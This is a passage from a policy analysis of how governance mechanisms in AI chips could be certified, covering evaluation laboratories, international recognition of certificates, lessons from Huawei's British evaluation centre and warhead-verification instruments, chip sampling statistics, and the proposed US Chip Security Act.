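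A provisional certificate would let chips ship on time, before the full evaluation is finished. For its interim certificates, NIST kept the laboratory testing and reduced the government's review. An AI chip scheme would probably have to keep the review and reduce the testing, because the testing takes longer. A regulator could, for example, issue a one-year certificate in month 12, after the design study and the first two months of attacks. If the chip then failed the evaluation, 100,000 units worth $3 billion might already be in use. A provisional certificate would therefore work best for chips with a renewable operating licence, which the regulator could let lapse.

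A scheme that is trying to save time may also be slow to certify new kinds of product. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the US programme planned to spend less time on other work, such as requests for guidance, while it cleared its backlog in 2024. Lawlor tells vendors to avoid such requests and nonstandard approaches where possible. The first AI chip with a governance mechanism could hardly avoid either, so its maker should allow extra time.

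### Firmware patches

Data-centre operators may update their chips' firmware several times a year, and each update can take a chip outside the terms of its certificate.

If the maker releases a security patch every three months and the authority takes two months to approve each one, owners must spend two thirds of the time running either patched firmware that isn't yet certified or certified firmware with a known flaw.

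US agencies and their suppliers already face this choice. NIST treats unvalidated encryption as no protection at all. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gives two options to companies whose old encryption modules were about to lose their active status before the replacements had been validated. They can keep the old module or move early to the new one, recording the choice as an open vulnerability either way. FedRAMP says it "cannot and will not" help them decide.

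That flexibility suits a company protecting its own customers' data. The owner of a governed AI chip might choose whichever version was easier to defeat, so the regulator would have to make the choice. It could publish a list of acceptable versions and check each chip's signed reports against it. The regulator might list a patch for 90 days once a laboratory had confirmed that it changed only the faulty code, and remove the flawed version after giving owners a short time to install the patch. The maker could use this route to get barely tested firmware accepted for three months at a time, so the regulator should require a full review before listing any patch that changes the counters or the rules for approving updates.

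Designers can also reduce the number of patches that need approval by giving the security block its own small program and preventing the rest of the chip's firmware from reading the block's keys or altering its counts. The maker can then update the other firmware without approval. The laboratory would have to test that separation thoroughly, because a weakness in it would let an ordinary performance update interfere with the mechanism.

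## Choosing evaluators that rivals will accept

The maker of an AI chip would normally choose and pay the laboratory that tests it. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, attributes the difficulty of evaluation to one party paying for protection while another bears the risk if it fails. With AI chips, the maker would pay, and an export-control agency or a foreign government would bear most of the risk.

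### What keeps a laboratory honest

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) points out that vendors will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The main defences are the authority's review of each report and its power to withdraw a laboratory's licence.

There is little public evidence that these defences work. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business. Authorities may correct weak laboratories in private, but the threat of losing a licence is probably less of a deterrent if authorities never carry it out.

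EUCC has added a new version of the problem by letting one company own both the laboratory and the body that reviews its work. atsec's certification body, which can issue certificates up to AVA_VAN.4, has approved two of atsec's own laboratories. Both laboratories still need accreditation and authorisation in their own countries, but accreditation varies between countries. European Accreditation organised a workshop in April 2026 because national bodies still needed to harmonise how they accredit EUCC laboratories.

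Governments sometimes exclude laboratories because of who owns them. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves electronic devices for sale, mostly after tests for radio interference. FCC (2026) reports that it had denied recognition to 23 laboratories, or withdrawn it from them, under rules against ownership or control by foreign adversaries. This shows that a regulator will act against a laboratory whose owner it distrusts, but it doesn't show whether a regulator will act against a laboratory for careless testing.

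An older model, in which government staff test products, avoids the vendor's influence. The Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Defense Department, recommended that testers work for the agency responsible for the computer system. The National Security Agency later evaluated products itself under the standard that followed. Murdoch and colleagues write that governments moved to commercial laboratories for economic reasons, and they think the decision needs regular review.

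In an AI chip scheme, the authority could assign the laboratory and pay it from a levy on each chip, so that a lenient laboratory would gain no extra customers. It could also send laboratories chips with planted flaws and publish how many each one found. These changes would help a regulator that trusts the authority, but not a rival government that doesn't.

### How far countries recognise each other's certificates

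Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), member countries accept certificates issued by other members. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 authorising members, which issue certificates, and 18 consuming members, which only accept them. Members do not have to be allies. Pakistan, a consuming member, has agreed to recognise certificates from India, an authorising member.

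The arrangement asks members to accept only fairly shallow evaluations. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* sets out the limits, and France's ANSSI describes the higher limits under SOG-IS, a European agreement from 2010:

| Agreement | Type of product | Highest level recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CCRA | Ordinary certificate | EAL2 |
| CCRA | Follows an international "collaborative" profile | EAL4 |
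| SOG-IS | Most products | EAL4 |
| SOG-IS | Smart cards, and hardware with a protective enclosure | EAL7 |

EUCC draws on much of the experience from SOG-IS. According to atsec, it has been the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition inside the EU since March 2026.

These limits would be a serious problem for an AI chip certified at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. An EU country would accept a German certificate in full, but the United States would only have to accept it as EAL2, which includes testing at AVA_VAN.2. Even recognition up to EAL4 under a collaborative profile would not be enough, because EAL4 includes only AVA_VAN.3. The worldwide arrangement therefore cannot oblige a country to accept another country's certificate for the level of attack testing that a governance mechanism needs.

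Neither China nor Russia belongs to the CCRA, and both run their own schemes. Both have adopted the text of Common Criteria as a national standard, so their evaluators use much the same vocabulary as Western ones. In China, the state-run China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center tests and certifies products. Since December 2023 it has also published lists of "secure and reliable" processors for government buyers, the first of which contained only Chinese designs. In Russia, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control certifies security products, while the FSB, the domestic intelligence service, handles encryption.

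China is not a member of the CCRA, but Chinese companies can still get certificates that CCRA members recognise. For example, the Dutch scheme certified a Huawei database at EAL4+ in 2022. China's absence therefore affects its laboratories and certification authorities more than its products.

Western governments are also becoming more selective about evaluators. The FCC has proposed to stop recognising laboratories in countries that have no reciprocal agreement with the United States, although it says more than 75 per cent of testing takes place in those countries. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), part of a planned revision of EU cybersecurity law, would bar any "high-risk supplier" from assessing products. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises buyers to consider a product's country of origin as well as its certificate.

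China has similar doubts about American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, but an American certificate confirming this would have been unlikely to settle the matter.

### Why a deeper evaluation is harder to share

A laboratory that sees only finished chips cannot rule out a hidden backdoor. Suppose a chip switches off its operation counter when it receives one particular 128-bit number. The chip would pass every ordinary test, and because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, a tester who tried a billion every second would need more than 10²¹ years on average to find the right one.

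An evaluator with the design files has a much better chance, because the circuit that recognises the number has to be in the design. But the same files would help a rival copy the chip, and help a hostile government find flaws and keep them secret for later use. US export controls cover advanced chip technology as well as chips, so NVIDIA might need a government licence to show the files to Chinese evaluators.

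An evaluation that rivals accept would therefore have to be thorough enough to find backdoors but reveal little that either side could use against the other. Governments have tried something similar before.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

In November 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists examined the equipment it sold to British telecoms companies. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products they tested. From 2014 a board supervised the work, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.

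The centre was good at finding flaws. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told telecoms companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and memory errors in code that anyone on the network could reach. The NCSC did not believe the flaws resulted from Chinese state interference.

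It was harder to show that the source code in Banbury was the code running in British networks. The staff tried to compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the software Huawei had shipped. They failed because some of Huawei's build tools could produce different output from the same input, and components with identical version numbers had different contents. More than eight years after the centre opened, the board could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

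By the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied matching code for eight product builds, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. It had also fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year. Yet the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

Huawei's ownership seems to have caused only minor problems. The auditors Ernst & Young concluded that the centre had operated independently in 2020, although Huawei fulfilled six of the nine hardware requests late. The board was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products.

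American trade policy did more damage. The United States put Huawei's British subsidiary, including the centre, on a sanctions list in May 2019. This reduced the centre's productivity, and Huawei eventually had to move it into a separate company. In May 2020 the United States tightened its rules on the chips Huawei could use, and the NCSC concluded that it might no longer be able to give sufficient assurance for some products. That July the British government announced that telecoms companies would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

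The centre shows that a suspicious government can examine a foreign company's products in depth if the company badly wants to sell there. The equivalent for AI chips would be a laboratory in China that NVIDIA paid for and Chinese intelligence vetted. Beijing might accept its findings, but Washington would probably never allow such a laboratory. The British experience also suggests that checking that the finished product matches its design deserves as much attention as searching for flaws. For an AI chip, that means comparing silicon with design files, which is harder than comparing two pieces of software.

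### Source-code reviews in Russia

Russia has required foreign companies to let approved laboratories inspect the source code of some security products before selling them there. Reuters reported in 2017 that companies including IBM, Cisco and SAP had agreed. The reviews took place in secure rooms meant to stop reviewers from copying or altering the code. Symantec stopped cooperating because it thought one of the laboratories was too close to the Russian government.

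One of the products, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's ArcSight, also helped protect the Pentagon's networks. The Russian laboratory said it told developers about any flaws before it told the government, but American officials could not confirm this. Reuters found no case in which a review led to a cyberattack. Even so, Congress passed a law in 2018 requiring companies to disclose such reviews when they sell to the Defense Department.

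Even in a secure room, reviewers can remember a flaw without copying any code, which is a problem when both sides use the product. AI chips would have the same problem if American and Chinese data centres used a common guarantee processor.

### Instruments for checking nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a closer parallel since the 1990s. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its full readings would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Researchers therefore put the detector behind an "information barrier", a simple computer that analyses the readings and shows only a green or red light.

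Both sides have to trust the instrument. The country that owns the warhead (the host) fears that it will store or transmit secrets. The inspector fears that it will show green no matter what is in the container. One solution is for them to design the instrument together and build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to examine. The host keeps the one that measured the warhead, because it may have recorded something secret.

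The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 and demonstrated prototypes, but never put one into routine use. Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007 and tested their jointly built instrument in exercises with a mock weapon. These projects suggest that a nuclear-armed state and an inspector can agree on a design. They offer much less evidence that the inspector can trust an instrument after the host has had possession of it, which is the usual situation for an AI chip.

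Rivals can check simple hardware more easily. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built an information barrier for warhead inspections around the 6502, a processor from 1975. A chip designed for home computers in the 1970s is unlikely to contain a backdoor meant for such inspections. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, so specialists can check all of them. An H100 has over 20 million times as many, which is a strong argument for putting a governance mechanism in a small separate processor.

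### Publishing the design

If the guarantee processor's design were public, each government could study it without asking the other for secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests building on open projects such as the OpenTitan security chip and seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers have mathematically proved key properties of its code. The paper notes that such projects have few resources but that governments could easily provide more.

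A finished design may not reveal why its designers made a particular choice. In the 1970s the National Security Agency influenced the design of DES, an American encryption standard, without explaining why. Outsiders suspected a backdoor for years, until researchers independently discovered an attack that parts of the design turned out to resist. Aarne and Petrie therefore want rival states to design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice as they make it. They consider this especially important for the protective enclosure, because nobody can prove that an enclosure is secure the way one can sometimes prove that software is correct.

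Publication also covers only what the design's owner is willing to release. A company might publish its guarantee processor but would not publish its whole accelerator, which includes the counters that supply the guarantee processor with data. And a published design doesn't show that the factory built the chip that way.

### Taking random chips apart

To check the factory, inspectors can select finished chips at random, remove their layers one by one, and compare images of the circuits with the design. If 1 per cent of the chips are substitutes, the chance that a random sample of n chips contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. The inspectors want this to be no more than 5 per cent, so

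n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

and they need 299 chips. The number rises quickly for rarer substitutions:

| Share of chips substituted | Chips to take apart | Value at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 | $900 million |

The calculation assumes that the production run is much larger than the sample, that nobody can predict or influence which chips the inspectors choose, and that the inspectors recognise every substitute they examine. If they recognised only half, they would need to examine 598 chips to detect a 1 per cent substitution. The result also applies only to the moment of sampling, because an owner can still alter a chip afterwards.

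Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand, and fully imaging only some of those. In a run of 300,000 chips, that would be 300 devices. If 1,000 of the chips were compromised, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 100 were, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Sampling therefore defends well against a backdoor in a whole production run but poorly against one in a few chips. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not direct the altered chips to a chosen buyer.

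Rivals can choose the sample fairly even if they distrust each other. Each side picks a secret random number and publishes a hash of it, so neither can change its number later. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the serial numbers of the chips to test. Neither side can control the result as long as both have to reveal their numbers.

Recognising a substitute is harder. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, found 37 of 40 small differences between electron-microscope images of four chips and the design files they were given. The most advanced of those chips used a 28-nanometre process, and today's AI chips have much finer circuits. Other researchers showed in 2013 that an attacker could weaken a random-number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, a change that ordinary images don't show. Researchers later found a way to make such changes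 visible, but inspectors would have to know to look for them.

A separate guarantee processor would make inspection easier. An older manufacturing process would give it larger features to photograph, and the inspectors would destroy much cheaper chips. At $50 each, a sample of 2,995 processors would cost about $150,000 instead of $90 million. The inspectors would still have to check that the maker had connected the processor to the accelerator correctly.

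### Two evaluations or two processors

Each side could also test the same chip in its own laboratory and accept it only if it passed. This requires no trust in the other side's evaluators, and a second evaluation would add little to the price of a chip. But each government would have to give samples, and probably design files, to its rival. A laboratory that found a flaw might report it only to its own government, which could approve the chip and exploit the flaw later. A government could also reject sound chips to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

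Aarne and Petrie describe another option, in which each of two rival blocs designs and makes its own guarantee processor. Every device contains both processors, which must produce matching outputs. To make a device sign a false report, an attacker would need to compromise both. A country outside the two blocs could also trust the device, unless it thought the blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie give the example of the security overhead rising from 5 to 10 per cent of the device's cost.

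Duplication protects against false reports better than against sabotage. If the device locks whenever the outputs differ, either bloc can build a processor that gives a wrong answer on a chosen date and shuts down the other bloc's chips. The device could instead keep running and report the disagreement, but then an attacker who compromised one processor could block enforcement. Duplicate processors are therefore better suited to recording past use, where a mismatch can prompt an inspection, than to enforcing automatic limits.

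Both processors also depend on the same information, so if the accelerator undercounts its operations, they will agree on the wrong total. Something also has to compare their outputs inside an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be strong. They advise against doing the same with guarantee processors, because one bloc could then hide a way to restrict the other's chips.

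### A shared facility

Evaluators from the two sides could instead work in one building, on computers with no outside connection, and take away only a report that both sides had approved. This would make it harder to copy design files, but the evaluators could still remember flaws they found, as in the Russian reviews. The host country could also interfere with visas or equipment, and sanctions could disrupt the work, as they did in Banbury.

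The facility could borrow the information barrier from warhead inspections. The chip maker would load its confidential layout into a sealed computer, the inspectors would supply images of randomly chosen chips, and the computer would display only "match" or "no match". The inspectors would never see the layout and would learn only whether the chips matched it, so someone they trusted would still have to examine the layout for backdoors. Both sides would also have to trust the computer, though it could be much simpler than an AI chip and would never leave the building.

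Openness may not be enough to overcome political distrust. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 where governments could inspect its source code, but the United States still banned sales of its software in 2024. American officials worried that Moscow could pressure the company, which no review of existing code could rule out. The same worry would apply to a chip maker that can sign new firmware. A rival government would therefore need a say in later updates as well as access to the original evaluation.

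## Deciding who issues the certificates

No government appears to have assigned an agency to certify AI chip governance mechanisms. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, comes closest. It would have the Secretary of Commerce require security mechanisms for exported AI chips, but it would not require anyone to certify them.

### Research, standards and certification

Government work on chip security can mean researching what is possible, writing a standard that describes what a good mechanism does, or certifying that particular chips meet that standard. Most published proposals are for research and standards.

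None of the six recommendations CNAS made in January 2024 was for certification. CNAS wanted the White House to set up a working group to get governance mechanisms built into every export-controlled data-centre chip. NIST would lead the group, with staff from several departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST would also write technical standards and publish reference implementations, working examples that companies can copy. The Commerce Department would encourage chip makers to do their own research by promising future access to export markets in return for specific security features. CNAS estimated that leading firms could harden their chips adequately in 18 months to four years.

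Two of its other ideas come closer to certification. The US cybersecurity agency CISA would organise attacks on the chips and pay outsiders for finding flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of chips already on sale. The Commerce Department would then allow exports to riskier places as a chip's security features improved. But the plan wouldn't define the attacker a chip must resist, set a pass mark or make the results public. An unclaimed prize could mean that the chip is strong or that the prize is too small.

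O'Gara et al. and Petrie and Aarne go further and suggest FIPS 140 as a model. That implies official certificates, but a scheme that closely copied FIPS 140 would not measure how hard a chip's protections are to defeat.

NIST has already done some of the groundwork. In 2018 it published guidelines on protecting firmware and recovering it after an attack, and in 2024 it published a catalogue of 98 ways hardware weaknesses can lead to security failures. It also held a hardware-security workshop in January 2026. The catalogue would help someone writing a protection profile avoid overlooking a threat, but it can't show which of the 98 problems a given chip has.

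### What the Chip Security Act requires

A Republican congressman offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) for the House defence bill on 28 June. It sets out the act as it stood that month. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ensure that every AI data-centre chip sent abroad has a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The Secretary would consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, but the text does not mention NIST.

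The broad definition of a mechanism includes timed location checks, periodic audits at the customer's site, and written statements from a US-headquartered company that it can account for all its chips. A company that uses written statements must certify that it keeps secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. This self-certification is the only certification in the text.

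The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law. The last column assumes that the president signs it on 31 December 2026:

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and mechanisms required on exports | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First review of possible enhancements | 2 years, then yearly for three years | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |
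| Enhanced mechanisms, if the Secretary wants them | 2 years after a review | End of 2030 for the first review |

The first stage leaves little room for new hardware. The mechanisms must use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, and a year is too short to design a chip, let alone evaluate one. The act also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or features, such as a kill switch, that might hinder the chip. A Secretary who imposed such requirements could expect a legal challenge, although this wording does not forbid them.

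Certification would fit better into the second stage, when the Secretary has to examine ways of preventing tampering, but even that schedule is tight. If work on a protection profile began in January 2027 and took 44 months, as it did for database software, the profile would be ready around the end of August 2030, leaving the Secretary four months to require enhancements from the first review. No laboratory would have tested a chip against the profile by then. Later reviews would allow more time.

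One part of these reviews resembles an attack-potential score. The Secretary must estimate "the expected costs to implement at-scale methods to tamper with" the chips or get around their protections. This suits a governance mechanism better than the smart-card method does, because it measures the cost in money of attacking many chips at once. But the text doesn't define "at scale", which matters because the cost per chip can fall sharply as the number of chips rises. It also sets no minimum cost, so a low estimate would not block a chip's export. The estimate could appear in a classified annex, where neither chip buyers nor foreign governments would see it.

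The Commerce Department could still introduce certification without another law. The definition's last category covers any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. The department could issue a regulation under which a mechanism inside a chip meets that standard only if it has a certificate at a stated level.

### Objections and the bill's progress

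The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that NVIDIA's own staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's decision on 30 November to require its monitoring software at many foreign data centres makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because while NVIDIA can evidently track the chips of customers who cooperate, neither Foster's account nor the software shows that tracking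 would work against an owner who attacks the chip. An independent evaluation would be the obvious way to test that.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines. The bill originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks, and the June version gives it a year. The June version also gives the Secretary more discretion. The version a House committee passed in March required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version requires it only to the extent consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations.

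The Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for new controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since acknowledged to senators that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

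The bill is not yet law, but its chances have improved. The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final package. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), this was the last approval the sponsors needed, and the text could appear within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and the negotiators may have changed the June wording. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of AI safety legislation puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 per cent, and a Brookings Institution researcher expects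 President Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill.

### What gives a certificate force

A certificate has no legal effect until a law, contract or treaty makes something depend on it. US federal agencies, which must already use FIPS-validated encryption, could also refuse to buy AI chips without a certified governance mechanism. This might spread the mechanism more widely, since chip makers prefer to sell one design to everyone. But such a purchasing rule would put no duty on private owners, and export-control agencies are not worried about chips the federal government owns.

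Export licences are a better fit. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence and change which sales need one quite quickly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a rule from November that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. In January 2026 the department set a precedent by requiring independent laboratory testing in the United States before companies could ship chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. Those tests concern the chip's performance, but a licence could require a security certificate in the same way.

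An export licence gives the government the most control before the chip leaves the country. If an authority withdraws the certificate a year after export, the Commerce Department can fine the exporter for breaking a condition or refuse a licence for the customer's next order, but it cannot recall the chips. Export rules also don't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make for themselves. The Chip Security Act would not apply to chips inside the United States either, so a rule about large training runs there would need a separate law.

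The June text also includes an incentive, similar to one CNAS had proposed: the Secretary must consider recommending looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. If a certificate let a chip maker sell to more countries, the maker would have a strong reason to pay for a thorough evaluation, but also to look for a lenient laboratory.

Importing countries can set conditions too. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements apply from December 2027, sets security rules for digital products sold in Europe. The European Commission can require a European certificate for a few critical categories, including smart cards and hardware with a protective enclosure. Those categories do not include AI accelerators, and the law is meant to protect users, whereas a governance mechanism constrains them. A country could also use its control over imports to keep governance mechanisms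 out. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's response to the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence package. Beijing might therefore treat a certificate that Washington required for export as a reason to refuse the chip.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Mandate | Technical staff | Independence | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
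| NIST | Writes US encryption standards and validates products, with no power over exports | Cryptographers and a small validation team | Civilian, but in the same department as the export-control bureau | Wide, though weakened by Dual EC |
| NIAP, the US Common Criteria scheme | Certifies products for US national security systems | Can draw on NSA specialists | Part of the NSA | Allies accept its certificates within agreed limits |
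| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Grants and refuses export licences | Mainly licensing officers and investigators | Enforces the policy that the certificate would support | Probably the lowest |
| Germany's BSI | Certifies under EUCC | Long experience with AVA_VAN.5 | Under the interior ministry | Full in the EU, limited elsewhere |
| France's ANSSI | Certifies under EUCC | Long experience with AVA_VAN.5 | Under the prime minister, separate from the intelligence services | Full in the EU, limited elsewhere |
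| EUCC | Sets rules for national bodies, which issue the certificates | Relies mostly on those bodies | Shared among member states | Full in the EU, limited elsewhere |
| Industry body | Whatever its members agree | Engineers from chip makers | Depends on who funds it | Depends on its members |

For export controls, the simplest arrangement would keep the work inside the Commerce Department, which contains both NIST and BIS. NIST could write the requirements and issue certificates, and BIS could require a certificate before granting a licence. NIST would need to hire people who can assess physical attacks on chips, because its current validation work is mostly checking conformance. Given the backlog of recent years, it would probably also need many more reviewers.

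The drawback is that one Secretary would oversee the certifier, the enforcer and the government's efforts to help American chip companies sell abroad. Under the June text, the Secretary could waive the act's requirements if they put too great a burden on US competitiveness. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. If a government wants to allow the export of a chip that has failed its evaluation, an open waiver is much better than a lenient certificate, because the waiver lets everyone see that the chip failed. NIST should therefore publish its decision before BIS considers the licence.

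NIAP has better access to people who know how states attack hardware. But its profiles mostly require only AVA_VAN.1, and its laboratories have little reason to maintain the skills for AVA_VAN.5. BSI and ANSSI already supervise evaluations at that level. The United States could use their experience without a new treaty, because the international recognition agreement limits only what members must accept from each other, and a US regulator could accept more. The regulator could write its own profile for AI chips and, once EUCC accommodated that profile, accept a German or French certificate at AVA_VAN.5 as proof of conformance. NVIDIA would have to show its design files to a European laboratory, but Washington would allow that much more readily than showing them to a Chinese one.

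An industry body could probably start work sooner than any government agency. But PCI works because the card networks neither make nor own the terminals and lose business if customers stop trusting cards. No company in the AI industry has a similar role. Chip makers want sales, and cloud companies own the chips that the mechanism would restrict. Lenders who accept AI chips as collateral have some interest in where the chips are, but little in what they compute. An industry body would be most useful for writing test methods, with a government agency deciding who passes.

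### Whether an intelligence agency can certify for foreigners

The NSA runs NIAP, and Canada's signals intelligence agency includes the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which runs FIPS validation jointly with NIST. Germany's BSI has been a civilian agency since 1991, but it grew out of a unit of the foreign intelligence service. A foreign buyer might reasonably worry that an agency with intelligence ties would approve a chip with a backdoor, or learn about a flaw from the laboratory's confidential report and keep it for its own use. The second could happen without anyone issuing a dishonest certificate. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a newly found vulnerability or keep it secret for intelligence work.

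Many foreign governments accept certificates from these agencies anyway, but most are allies and use the certificates mainly for ordinary products that they could replace. There is also a good argument for involving intelligence agencies, because few other organisations know what a well-funded state can do to a chip. A certifier without that knowledge might seriously underestimate the attacker.

The objection is much stronger for claims about backdoors than for claims about resistance to smugglers. Other governments have some reason to believe an NSA report that a smuggler could not defeat a location check, because a false report would undermine America's own export controls. But a rival has little reason to believe the NSA when it reports that the same chip contains no hidden way to shut it down, since the United States would benefit from having one. An American scheme could therefore use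 NSA specialists to attack the chips while a civilian agency wrote the public requirements and issued the certificates. Foreign buyers could get a second opinion about backdoors from an agency they trust.

Moving the work to NIST would only partly answer the objection, because the law requires NIST to consult the NSA on its standards. NIST's best defence is to work in public, as it did when it chose AES, the most widely used cipher, through an open international competition won by two Belgian cryptographers. Even this may not persuade a determined rival. In 2025 China began to develop its own quantum-resistant encryption standards, although NIST had chosen its standards through a similar competition.

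A certificate from one side's agency alone would probably not be enough for a treaty between rivals. A possible alternative is the system used by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which designates national laboratories that pass regular proficiency tests, including some in the United States, Russia and China. It sends each sample from an investigation to at least two of them. A treaty body for AI chips could similarly issue a certificate only after laboratories from both sides had approved the same chip. The treaty would have to specify what happens when the laboratories disagree and who decides whether a new chip needs another evaluation.

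The comparison with chemistry has limits. Two competent laboratories that analyse the same sample should get the same answer, but two teams looking for weaknesses in a chip may find different ones. A proficiency test with planted flaws would expose an incompetent laboratory, but not one that reported every planted flaw and gave a real one to its own government.
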